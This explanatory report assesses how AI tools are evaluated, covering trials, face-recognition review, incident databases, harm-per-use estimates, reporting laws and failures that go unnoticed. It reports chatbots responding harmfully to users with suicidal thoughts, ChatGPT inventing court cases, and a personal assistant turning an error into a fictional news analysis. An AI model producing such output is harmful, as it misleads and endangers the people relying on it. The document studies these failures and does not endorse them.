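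The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools on one kind of work, and METR's later data suggest a speedup. In February 2026, METR reported that developers returning from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have saved no time. METR thought they probably understated the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the developers were withholding some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial may therefore have missed the tasks where AI helped most.

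Users may keep misjudging how AI tools affect their speed even after the tools stop slowing them down. If staff say in a survey that a tool saves them an hour a day, their answers show that they like it, which matters, but not that it saves an hour. An agency also shouldn't reject a tool just because it feels slow. Timing similar tasks with and without the tool, in random order, would show whether it saves time, at little expense.

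### The person who checks the match

Agencies often answer worries about false alerts by saying that a person reviews every alert. How much this helps depends on how well people spot the software's mistakes. Two studies from 2026 tested this for faces.

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of passport-style photographs to 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs chosen with one of four commercial algorithms. Three pairs showed the same person, and nine showed two different people whom the algorithm would have wrongly matched at some threshold. The volunteers did not know what the algorithm had decided.

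Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs that only a lenient threshold would match as the same person, and 21% of the pairs similar enough to pass a strict threshold. Their detection rate therefore fell from about 91% to 79%, while the share of mistakes they let through more than doubled. The paper's discussion incorrectly says that detection rates dropped by more than half.

A strict threshold leaves far fewer mistakes for people to catch when they check the results, so it isn't necessarily risky. The table applies the volunteers' rates to a million comparisons between strangers.

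| Strictest threshold the pair would pass | False matches by the algorithm | Share accepted by reviewers | False matches that survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false match in 1,000 | 900 | 8.5% | 77 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | about 10% | 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 21% | 2 |

At the most lenient threshold, an agency would receive the false matches in all three rows, and its reviewers would miss about 88 of them. At the strictest threshold, they would miss about two. The real numbers would probably be lower, because the researchers used the most similar pairs in each range. Agencies mainly concerned about false matches should still prefer strict thresholds, but they shouldn't expect reviewers to catch nearly all the remaining mistakes.

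The choice of algorithm also mattered. The four algorithms had similar accuracy, but the published figures imply that, at the strictest setting, volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from the best two and 29% from the worst. Some algorithms apparently confuse people who also look alike to humans, while others make mistakes that a person can easily see. Standard accuracy tests would not show a buyer this difference.

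The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine matches, although these were deliberately hard ones. Trained examiners would probably make fewer errors of both kinds. Reviewers in a police office might do worse, because the photographs are often poor and the reviewer usually knows that the computer has already found a match. British officers using live facial recognition have an advantage over reviewers who only compare photographs, because they can talk to the person in front of them.

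Detectives trying to identify a suspect from a video may search a database for the face, then show a witness a line-up of the best match and five *fillers*, photographs of people they know to be innocent. If the witness picks the match, the choice looks like independent confirmation. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested what happens when the culprit isn't in the database and the best match is an innocent look-alike.

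The researchers recruited 104 students, who first learned a "culprit's" face by separating photographs of him from photographs of similar men. After a short break, the students looked at six line-up photographs one at a time and said whether each was the man they remembered. The researchers varied the size of the database that supplied the look-alike.

| Images searched | Picked the look-alike | Picked a filler | Correctly picked nobody |
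|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Students picked the look-alike about as often as any one of the five fillers (about 6% of choices each) when the database was smallest, and more than twice as often as the average filler when it was largest. When they made a choice, they were also slightly more confident in line-ups from the largest database (6.2 out of 10) than in those from the 5,000-image database (5.4).

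A larger database, like a longer watchlist, is more likely to contain someone who closely resembles the culprit, and the software is designed to find that person. A witness who then views the line-up is judging the same resemblance that put him in it, so the witness's agreement with the software adds much less evidence than it seems to. The search that led Detroit police to wrongly arrest Robert Williams used a database of about 49 million photographs.

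The exact figures are uncertain. The result for the largest database comes from 21 cases in which a witness chose a look-alike, spread over six line-ups, so one or two very similar faces could account for much of the jump. All the faces were of Black men, and all the witnesses were students at one university. But earlier research on face recognition also found closer look-alikes in larger databases, so the direction of the result is believable. A new Indiana law addresses the problem by barring police from holding a line-up after a facial recognition search unless they have other evidence against the suspect.

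### Where trials fall short

Trials are slow and expensive, especially when the outcome is rare. Even with more than 100,000 women, MASAI was too small to show whether AI support reduces interval cancers. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need roughly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A police force testing whether cameras prevent murders would face a similar problem, and it would have far fewer streets to assign than Sweden has women to screen. It could test the effect on common crimes such as theft, but would have to infer the effect on murders.

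A trial can be harder to run when the tool is successful, as METR found when developers didn't want to work without AI. Agencies may also refuse to switch off a system they believe in. Evaluators can often avoid this problem by switching the system on at different sites in random order, as in the septic-shock trial. Every site eventually receives it, and the sites still waiting serve as the comparison.

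Tools also change before the results appear. MASAI's last participant joined in December 2022, but the results on interval cancers came out in January 2026 and apply to version 1.7.0 of the software. Epic replaced its sepsis model a year after the Michigan study. A hospital would be mistaken to trust or reject a new version because of how an earlier one performed.

Researchers cannot repeat a five-year trial for every update, but they can run a new version on stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses they know, much as the National Physical Laboratory reuses its recordings of volunteers. This takes days instead of years and would show whether the software itself had become worse at finding cancers. Radiologists might still respond differently to the new version's advice, and only another comparison in real use could measure that.

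## What incident databases show

Audits and trials usually examine one tool at a time, whereas an *incident database* collects reports of harms and failures involving all kinds of AI, mostly from the news. One database has an entry for the bag of crisps that Omnilert's software mistook for a gun at Kenwood High School. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this case as an example in its study of incidents involving children. These databases are good evidence that a kind of failure happens, and often of how it happens, but poor evidence of how often, because most failures are never recorded in them and nobody knows how much the tools involved in the recorded failures were used.

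### The main collections

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he recalls that aviation had become safe by studying past accidents, while AI companies kept repeating each other's mistakes. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether it belongs. According to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, the editors accept reports of alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system played a part.

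The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software instead. Its monitor takes groups of articles from a news service and classifies each group with language models as describing an incident, a *hazard* that could plausibly lead to one, or neither.

| Collection | Run by | How an entry gets in |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | People submit reports and editors review them |
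| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | Language models select from news articles |
| AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) | AIAAIC, an independent initiative | Editors select cases |
| AI Incident Tracker | Researchers at MIT | Language models classify the AI Incident Database's entries |

These methods produce very different totals. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, while the OECD had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Of the 1,331 child-related incidents that Jiao and colleagues gathered, 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

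The OECD's total is larger partly because its software counts some events more than once. It groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit filed months after an accident can become a second incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the OECD, AIAAIC and AI Incident Database collections in September 2026, keeping only cases of actual harm since 2016 and combining entries about the same event. Of the merged incidents, 6,129 came only from the OECD's list, which then had about 17,000 entries.

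The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates but depends on a small group of readers. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, mostly after coming across an article about an incident.

MIT's tracker sorts the same entries by type and severity, but severity is hard to rate consistently. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are too few for a precise figure, but a chart of "severe" incidents over time depends on which person or model rated them.

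### Growth, and what is growing

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Growth has continued in 2026. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counts 148 new entries in the database for May to July.

| Period | New entries |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
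| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |

The first two figures come from Atherton's roundups for autumn 2025 and the following winter, and the third from gaps in the numbering. All four count entries by the date editors added them, and the events may be much older. For example, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that reports of driverless-car incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the database. Editors also keep adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), so the total for 2025 will probably rise.

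The OECD's monthly count of AI incidents reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. But the OECD (2025) notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which means other news about AI has grown even faster than reports of harm.

Much of what the databases record is deliberate misuse. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews sorted 346 incidents from 2025 and found deepfakes in 179. In a voice-cloning scam, the tool works as the scammer intends, so such cases are little help in judging whether a hospital's or police force's tool makes mistakes. The mix is different for large companies. Of 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Allmendinger and colleagues classified 796 (42%) as system failures, which include false information, unreliable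 performance and security weaknesses.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an event must pass before a database counts it. Different harms drop out at each.

| Filter | What must happen | An example of what drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | A tumour that the software and the doctor both missed |
| Attribution | Somebody realises that AI was involved | A refused benefit claim, if the letter doesn't mention software |
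| Recording | Somebody writes it down and keeps the record | A mistaken police stop that officers never log |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A complaint that a company settles privately |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A story in a small local paper, especially one not in English |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | A slow harm spread over many people, with no single event |

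The Kenwood case passed all six. It involved armed police, a frightened student and an American school, and the software's mistake was easy to explain in a headline. The county had thousands of other Omnilert alerts, and staff dismissed nearly all of them without anyone outside hearing about it. The misread plates in Roseville stayed in police records until journalists obtained those records.

Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. In their example, no applicant can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone noticing the pattern.

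The losses multiply. If each of the six filters lets through half of the events that reach it, the database records one event in 64. If growing public interest in AI raises each share to 60%, the database records about one in 21, so the count triples even though AI has done no more harm than before.

### An arrest record listed as a harm

Some entries do not describe failures. The Metropolitan Police published its Croydon results as a success, but the OECD's monitor lists them as an AI incident. The entry, *London Police's AI Facial Recognition Leads to 173 Arrests, Sparks Privacy Concerns*, includes an AI-generated explanation for the label. The explanation calls the arrests and the fall in crime "realized harms and benefits" and cites campaigners' privacy and civil rights concerns.

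People who believe that scanning 470,000 faces violates people's rights will agree with calling this an incident. But by that standard every use of the cameras is an incident, including those that never made the news. People who object only to mistakes would count one false alert. A total that adds this entry to a wrongful arrest in Detroit and a fatal car crash doesn't measure any one thing.

Even an undisputed harm can be hard to count. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues ask whether a database should record this as one incident or as a separate one for each family. Either choice is defensible, but counting each family separately adds many more incidents to the total. The researchers also point out that nobody knows exactly when the algorithm came into use, or when to say the harm ended,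 since some children went into foster care.

### Harm divided by use

Even a complete list of failures would not show whether AI was becoming safer, as Santoro (2026) explains in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. If reported harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, people may be better at noticing and reporting failures, or twice as many people may be using AI. Telling these apart requires a *denominator*, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, also called *exposure*.

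Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately. An analyst first writes a precise question that states who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count and over what period. The analyst then estimates both quantities for two periods, using official counts where they exist and otherwise combining partial sources or asking experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. The analyst then assigns one of four labels based on the two trends.

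| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Use rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Use falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

The paper's main example is how often chatbots encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when Americans turn to them for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 described individual people. Three others reported safety tests, and three were general accounts, including one based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The researchers used a language model to estimate how many conversations the entries covered, and the general accounts raised the 2025 estimate above 10,000. The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one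 case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They then estimated the totals from other sources.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

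Harm from chatbots rose, but use rose faster, so harm per use fell and the label is "mitigating". Someone who saw only the database entries could easily have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. A crisis service planning its staffing needs to know the total harm, while a parent choosing a chatbot needs to know the rate.

### How far to trust the chatbot estimate

The estimate depends on several assumptions, mostly based on figures that OpenAI published about its own product:

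- In any week, 0.15% of users have a conversation that shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI reported this in October 2025, and the researchers applied it to every chatbot and to both years.
- ChatGPT responded badly in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, and in 8% from October. Other chatbots did the same.
- About 18% of ChatGPT's users are American, and web traffic shows how many people use its competitors.

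The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so their conclusion that harm per use fell depends entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models. They kept that share at 60% for the first 19 months, so all of the improvement comes from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and updated in October. OpenAI ran these tests on what it called "challenging" conversations, so 60% may well be too high for ordinary ones. Harm per use may still have fallen, but the harm estimates, which are in the millions, are very rough.

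The annual totals also don't show that harm, though higher in 2025 as a whole, had fallen by the end of that year to roughly its level at the start of 2024. About 34 million Americans used chatbots each week in January 2024 and, on these assumptions, had about 31,000 harmful conversations a week. By December 2025 there were 243 million weekly users but only about 29,000 harmful conversations a week. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

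They give their own reading a weight of 58.6%, with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". These weights are more cautious than ordinary probabilities because their method moves weight to "unclassifiable" whenever the direction is in doubt. Before that shift, the error margins they chose imply about an 82% chance that harm per conversation fell by more than about 5%, and about a 14% chance that it rose by at least as much.

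The calculation treats errors in the harm and exposure estimates as independent, although the researchers derived one from the other. An error in the number of users, for example, would change both figures by the same factor and leave the rate unchanged. A more serious problem is that OpenAI's percentages may be inaccurate or may not apply to its competitors, whose share of use grew from about 20% to 40% over the two years. The percentages for Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, may be quite different. Similar figures from the other companies could resolve this, but a simulation can't.

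Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried something similar for advanced AI as a whole in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by a company that works on insuring AI. They combined database entries, lawsuits and companies' enforcement figures into an index of incidents, which roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Their index of use grew much faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

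The size of the fall depends heavily on how use is measured. Business spending on AI models grew 25-fold, and database incidents per dollar spent fell by 91%. The only comparison within a single company showed a much smaller fall. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's enforcement actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. Enforcement figures also include harms that were prevented, and they rise when the company searches harder. Trout and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and claim only that use is growing faster than incidents, which their data support.

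### Driverless cars

Santoro considers driverless cars the one area of AI largely free of the denominator problem. US companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and California also collects the number of miles driverless cars travel there.

From these reports, Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 driverless-car crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged property without injuring anyone. Distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million. The crash rate therefore fell from 9.4 per million miles to 5.4, and they give "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

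Even here, part of the denominator is an estimate. The industry's national mileage figures stop in May 2025, so the researchers estimated later mileage by scaling up the figures announced by Waymo, the largest operator. Waymo had driven about 49% of the industry's miles but accounted for 68% of the crash reports, and the researchers used the average of these percentages as Waymo's share of the mileage. Using 49% instead would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles in 2025, and using 68% would give about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so we can be fairly confident that the rate fell, but not of its exact value in 2025.

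News reports miss many driverless-car crashes. Abraham and colleagues found only 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 in the AI Incident Database, which draws mainly on news reports, while companies reported seven times as many crashes in 2024 alone. The reported crash rate doesn't show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, because that would require the human rate for crashes of the same severity on similar roads.

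### Lists of wrongful arrests and stops

Critics of police technology often cite lists of people it has harmed. By the end of 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had documented ten wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches, two of them in that year, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The Institute for Justice has collected dozens of cases in which police stopped innocent motorists because of license plate readers.

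Incident databases have the same limitation as a vendor's success stories. Each wrongful arrest shows that a tool can produce a false match, but the databases include only cases that went wrong, not the total number of searches.

The total number of facial recognition searches is unknown. Seven US federal agencies had made about 60,000 by April 2023, but nobody has counted those by state and local police, who make most of them. If local police made a million searches and the ACLU found every wrongful arrest, the rate would be one wrongful arrest per 100,000 searches. If they made only 100,000 searches and nine in ten wrongful arrests were not reported in the news, it would be one per 1,000. The published evidence can't rule out either rate. Mengesha and colleagues label the trend "unclassifiable".

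A list of harms can still settle some questions without an error rate. One wrongful arrest refutes a claim that human review always prevents them, and the person arrested is owed a remedy whatever the error rate. Ten documented cases also establish a minimum, which is useful when an agency says it knows of none.

Individual cases are also the best way to find out how things go wrong. The Kenwood incident showed that a principal could act on an alert after safety staff had cancelled it. A school with the same system can fix that without knowing how common it is. News reports may not have enough detail for this, though. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public databases usually lack the records needed to establish a cause, such as logs of what the system did and what information it had. At Kenwood, by contrast, a state inspector general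 could interview the people involved.

### Who has to report what

Companies know most about their own failures but have good reason to keep quiet about them. McGregor explains that a frank internal account of what went wrong is what a lawyer suing the company would want to find. Some laws now require reports anyway.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
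| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced AI | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | State authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A few developers of the most advanced AI | Much the same as in California | State authorities |
| US medical-device rules | Device makers and hospitals | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | The Food and Drug Administration or the device's maker |

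In April 2026, Santoro wrote that the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents would start in August, although the European Commission had already proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. The Act also doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the reports.

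California gives developers 15 days to report and New York will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws deal with catastrophes, so neither would require developers to report a misread number plate or a missed case of sepsis. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and create a path towards federal reporting. McGregor expects its details to be politically difficult and suggests that governments start with security incidents, which companies are already used to sharing.

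Of these, medical-device reports come closest to covering the tools hospitals buy, and the Food and Drug Administration publishes many of them. But they still don't record how often the tools were used, so they can't give an error rate. A doctor who doesn't realise that software contributed to a missed diagnosis also won't report it.

Santoro describes three possible denominators for AI in medicine: every output the software produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to an output, and every patient visit during which the software was running. The choice greatly affects the error rate for Epic's sepsis model, which at one score every 15 minutes produces 192 scores during a two-day visit. One harmful error in that visit would be a rate of 1 in 192 by output but 1 in 1 by visit. Counting decisions seems the most useful because it covers the moments when the software could have changed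 a patient's care, but most hospital record systems don't log these decisions.

Company filings are another possible source. Companies registered with the SEC must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved told investors before and after each one. They used language models to sort the incidents and disclosures into 24 types of risk.

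| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies were much more likely to disclose a risk when it could cost them money. They had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which can lead to recalls and lawsuits, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation or damage to independent news outlets. The missing disclosures aren't necessarily illegal, since a harm to the public may cost investors nothing. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure has fallen over time, from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

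The match is generous, because a general warning that AI may produce inaccurate results counts as disclosure of any later incident of that type. Tesla, for example, had warned about the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, but such a warning doesn't include the number of crashes. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, so an investor relying on their filings would not have learned of the other 1,868.

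## Failures that nobody reports

An incident database can only include failures that somebody noticed and made public. In three studies from 2026, researchers looked at how AI failures escape notice. One study drew on a search of chatbot logs, another on published incidents sorted by how they were discovered, and the third on an engineer's written analyses of what went wrong.

### A hundred thousand conversations

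*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) uses a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Potts and Sudhof removed explicit material, attempts to trick the chatbot and immediate refusals, then drew 100,000 English conversations at random.

AI models then judged whether each conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted. A failure was "visible" if the user corrected the chatbot, complained or repeated the request, and "invisible" if the user did none of these. In "mixed" cases, the user caught some problems and missed others.

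| Outcome | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible failure | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| Visible failure | 7,632 | 12% |
| No failure | 37,443 | |

Potts and Sudhof sorted the failures that users missed into eight patterns. In the most common, the "walkaway", the user leaves with the problem unsolved and doesn't say so. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot gives a competent answer to a question the user didn't ask. In a "confidence trap", it confidently states something false and the user accepts it. Each of these three was more common than all the visible failures together. In four rarer patterns, the chatbot drifts off the subject, repeats itself, contradicts itself or only partly recovers from a mistake. The eighth, a catch-all for failures with no clear cause, applied to only ten conversations.

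Short conversations raise the 79% figure considerably. In 63% of the sample, the user sent one message, got one reply and left. Because the user wrote nothing after the reply, almost any failure in these conversations counts as invisible. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible, which is a better guide to how often people who keep talking to a chatbot don't object to its mistakes.

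### Who decided that a conversation had failed

Only AI models read the 100,000 conversations. Three models first tagged each turn with signals such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration". One of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then decided whether each conversation had failed, using only a short report of the tags. Potts and Sudhof chose this method because Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of these decisions when they worked from the reports, compared with 86% when they read the conversations.

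But two models that read the same report will tend to agree even if the report is wrong. They agreed much less about the tags, scoring only 0.49 out of 1 for factual errors after correcting for chance. Potts and Sudhof each reviewed 100 conversations by hand while working out the patterns, but their published agreement figures compare one AI model with another, not with a person.

An overly strict judge would also inflate the invisible share. If the judge marks a good answer as a failure, the user has nothing to complain about, so the case is counted as an invisible failure. Walkaways can be miscounted in the same way, since satisfied users also leave without comment. If 20,000 of the 49,368 invisible failures were adequate answers, the invisible share would fall from 79% to 69%. So even with many labelling errors, it could still be true that most failures draw no complaint, but the finding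 that 63% of conversations failed would be too high.

Both authors work for the company Bigspin AI, and Potts is also at Stanford University. They recommend their eight patterns as a tool for monitoring AI products, and their result supports that recommendation. They have released their data and code, so a sceptic could have people relabel a few hundred conversations.

Potts and Sudhof then gave 2,000 of the one-message requests to newer models. The paper lists four (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), although its abstract says three. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

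A large improvement is plausible, although Opus was partly grading its own answers. The starting figure is odd, because if only 41.7% of one-message conversations failed, an overall rate of 63% would require about 98% of the longer ones to have failed. The finding that failures stayed invisible is much less convincing, because no user saw the new answers or could have objected to them.

### Thirty-six public failures

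*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collects 36 incidents from court documents, regulators' filings, academic papers, company post-mortems and the press. In one, a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited six court cases invented by ChatGPT. Bajaj classed 19 of the 36 incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert went off and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

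| Type of failure | What went wrong | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The tests or monitoring meant to catch errors | 5 of 5 | 720 hours |
| Safety and compliance | Output that broke a law or policy, or invented a citation | 8 of 13 | 72 hours |
| Model drift | The model's behaviour changed without its operator knowing | 2 of 4 | 120 hours |
| Integration | The connection between the model and other software | 4 of 10 | 48 hours |
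| Infrastructure | Servers and other computing equipment | 0 of 4 | 2 hours |

The median length of all 36 incidents was 72 hours. That includes incidents that set off alarms, so it is not the typical length of a silent failure.

Every evaluation failure was silent because Bajaj defines these as failures of the monitoring itself. Of the other 31 incidents, 14 (45%) were silent. A second engineer independently sorted 20 of the incidents by type and agreed with Bajaj every time, but did not check which were silent, so that judgement is Bajaj's alone. Bajaj's sources include the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which was not AI.

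Published cases can't show what share of all AI failures are silent, even if every case is labeled correctly. Suppose there are 900 loud failures and 100 silent ones. Silent failures can do more damage before anyone stops them, so perhaps 18% of them end up in court or the news, compared with 2% of the loud ones. The public record would then contain 18 of each. Now suppose there are 100 loud failures and 900 silent ones, but most silent failures are never discovered, so only 2% become public, compared with 18% of the loud ones. The record would again contain 18 of each. So if half of the published failures are silent, the true share could be 10% or 90%.

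The differences between types of failure are more believable than the overall figure, though each row has few cases. Standard monitoring detects the error from a crashed server but not an invented court case.

### How an error message became a news analysis

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac and sends the results to its owner through chat apps. Wu, who built and runs it, wrote post-mortems of 22 incidents from April to June 2026 in which something failed while every automated indicator stayed green. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks.

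Four of the 22 incidents involved what Wu calls "fail-plausible" behaviour, in which the system turns an internal error into convincing but false text. One began with a single bad character:

1. Every night, a job uses an AI model to extract the main points from about 290 notes. One night, some text copied from the web contained a malformed character, which cut the request to the model short.
2. The software that passes requests to the model rejected the incomplete one and returned an error message.
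3. The job printed the error message to the same channel it used for results. The script that called it therefore saved the message as if it were one of the main points.
4. The job then asked a model to find connections between the main points. Faced with a file full of error messages, the model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models, and the crisis was fictional.)
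5. The system sent this analysis to the owner as part of a routine digest.

No alarm went off, because each component had worked as designed. The most important part of the repair was a one-symbol change that sent error messages to a separate channel.

The incidents went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. The longest was a failing backup to an external disk. The operating system was blocking both the backup and the diagnostic tools that Wu used to investigate. The tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. In another incident, 67 of the automated checks had run no code for months but passed every time.

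People found about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output and thinking something looked wrong. That share is partly due to how Wu chose the incidents, since silent failures exclude any that the tests caught. Wu judged that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of the first 15 incidents in advance, but that checks added afterwards would stop 13 of them from happening again.

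These percentages come from one system with one attentive owner, so they may not apply elsewhere. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, the AI model that also helped build the system and drafted the paper, and no outsider checked the classifications. The collection also includes only failures that were eventually discovered. The longest of these went unnoticed for 60 days, but a failure that is still undiscovered could have lasted longer.

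### Three meanings of "silent"

The three studies use different definitions, so their percentages aren't comparable.

| | What counts as silent | If a user complains | If an alert arrives but explains nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potts and Sudhof | The user gives no sign of a problem | Not silent | Not considered |
| Bajaj | No monitoring alert goes off | Still silent | Not silent |
| Wu | No usable error signal reaches a person | Silent until then | Silent |

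Many of the failures that Potts and Sudhof call visible would be silent under Bajaj's definition, because a user who tells a chatbot it is wrong doesn't usually trigger an alert at the company that runs it. Wu defines silent failures most broadly. One of the assistant's jobs failed for two days with the alert "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", when the real cause was that a backup AI service had used up its free allowance. Wu counts that as silent because the alert gave the owner nothing to act on.

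In all three studies, the failures that escaped notice often looked like normal work. Anyone can notice a crash, and simple software can detect a missing reply, but the same software can't detect a false sentence that arrives on time and in good grammar. To spot the error, a reader has to know the right answer, and people often ask a chatbot because they don't know it. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and can see that the code doesn't run.

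Omissions are even harder to notice. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), AI models used to check medical notes do little better than chance at spotting missing information, possibly because an omission leaves no text for them to check.

### Errors in medical notes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor is supposed to correct and sign. Doctors may rely on that note years later, so a plausible error can do harm long after anyone remembers the conversation.

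At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and checked 356 of the drafts for errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of these drafts left out something the doctor would have included and 11.5% contained something invented. In 5.3%, the doctor found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly listed the patient as having diabetes, and another included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain.

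The doctors had volunteered, and most checked fewer than the 20 drafts they were asked to check. They also judged their own consultations from memory, usually on the same day, so they could miss an omission if they had forgotten the detail themselves.

Doctors rarely report errors unless asked. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied 50,123 consultations at a large hospital system, where doctors could comment on each draft in the scribe's app. They wrote 467 comments, of which about 390, or 0.8% of consultations, were potentially related to safety. At Davis, doctors who had agreed to check drafts raised a concern about 32% of them, 40 times the rate. The hospitals differ, and some of the Davis concerns were trivial, but most of the gap probably comes from doctors who fix errors without reporting them. Of the 470 doctors in Dai's study, 415 never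 commented, while one wrote 151 comments.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations with no real patients. They used AI models to find and verify errors, and 31% of the 565 notes had at least one. In one telephone consultation, the doctor said that an examination wasn't possible, but the note had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

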